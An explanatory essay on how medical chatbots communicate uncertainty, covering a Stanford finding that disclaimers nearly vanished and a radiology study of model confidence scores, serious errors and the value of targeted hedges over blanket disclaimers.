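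Chatbots now rarely warn patients about their limits. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* describes a Stanford test of 18 commercial models. The images included 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my chest x-ray mean?" When models answered questions about images, the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. For medical questions without images, it fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

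The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model is not a licensed professional and that its answer doesn't replace medical advice. An answer such as "this may be pneumonia, and a doctor should examine you" might not have counted, although it helps the patient more than many disclaimers do. The test therefore shows that standard warnings have almost disappeared, but it doesn't show that chatbots have stopped expressing doubt. It also didn't measure whether patients act differently when they see a warning.

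Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, studied answers about written radiology reports instead of images. Three language models, all now outdated, answered 2,000 simulated patient questions with and without the patient's personal details, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Of the errors serious enough to threaten a patient's safety, 88% came with a confidence of 8 or more. (The paper's count of these errors is 146 in one place and 131 in another.)

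The models gave high confidence to nearly all their answers, so that figure doesn't show that they were especially confident when wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its confidence at 8 or more for about 97% of all its answers, but for only 16 of its 26 serious errors. Flagging the other 3% of its answers would have caught the remaining ten serious errors, so its scores were somewhat useful. GPT-4o mini's scores were much less useful, since 106 of its 113 serious errors had high confidence. The scores were also separate from the text of the answers, so they don't show how certain the answers would have sounded to a patient.

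Even experts sometimes missed a serious error in a fluent answer at first. GPT-4o mini summarized a report that described four broken ribs and a dislocated hip by writing that there were "no serious fractures detected". Two of three radiologists first gave the answer full marks, and the third called it ambiguous or incomplete. They changed their ratings to a serious error only after reading an explanation from the AI system that had graded the same answer. A patient would be much less likely to notice the mistake.

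A chatbot may also fail to convey a radiologist's hedges when it explains a report. Shin and colleagues found that the models answered 98% of questions about medical terms well, but only 82% of those in the "diagnostic confidence" category, the lowest rate of the ten categories.

### A general disclaimer and a hedge on one finding

A disclaimer that appears under every answer can't help a reader decide which answers to doubt. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and 20 are wrong. With the same disclaimer on all of them, each claim still has a 20% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the model instead hedges 12 of the 20 wrong claims and 8 of the 80 right ones:

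| | Claims | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Not hedged | 80 | 8 | 10% |

A radiologist with little time could check the 20 hedged claims first and find more than half of the errors. A patient could start by asking the doctor about those claims.

A disclaimer has the advantage of not requiring the model to identify which of its claims are doubtful, which current models often can't do. Hedges placed at random would be no more informative than a disclaimer, and could lead readers to trust the unhedged claims too much. A disclaimer can also include advice for the patient to see a doctor, which is sensible even when the chatbot is right.

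The Stanford researchers want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer, worded according to how serious the question is, how much harm an error could do and how likely the user is to misunderstand. For a chest X-ray with a possible pneumothorax, that could mean telling the patient to go to an emergency department now. A patient with an uncertain but dangerous finding would need both a hedge, to show how likely an error is, and a warning like this one, because of the harm an error could do.
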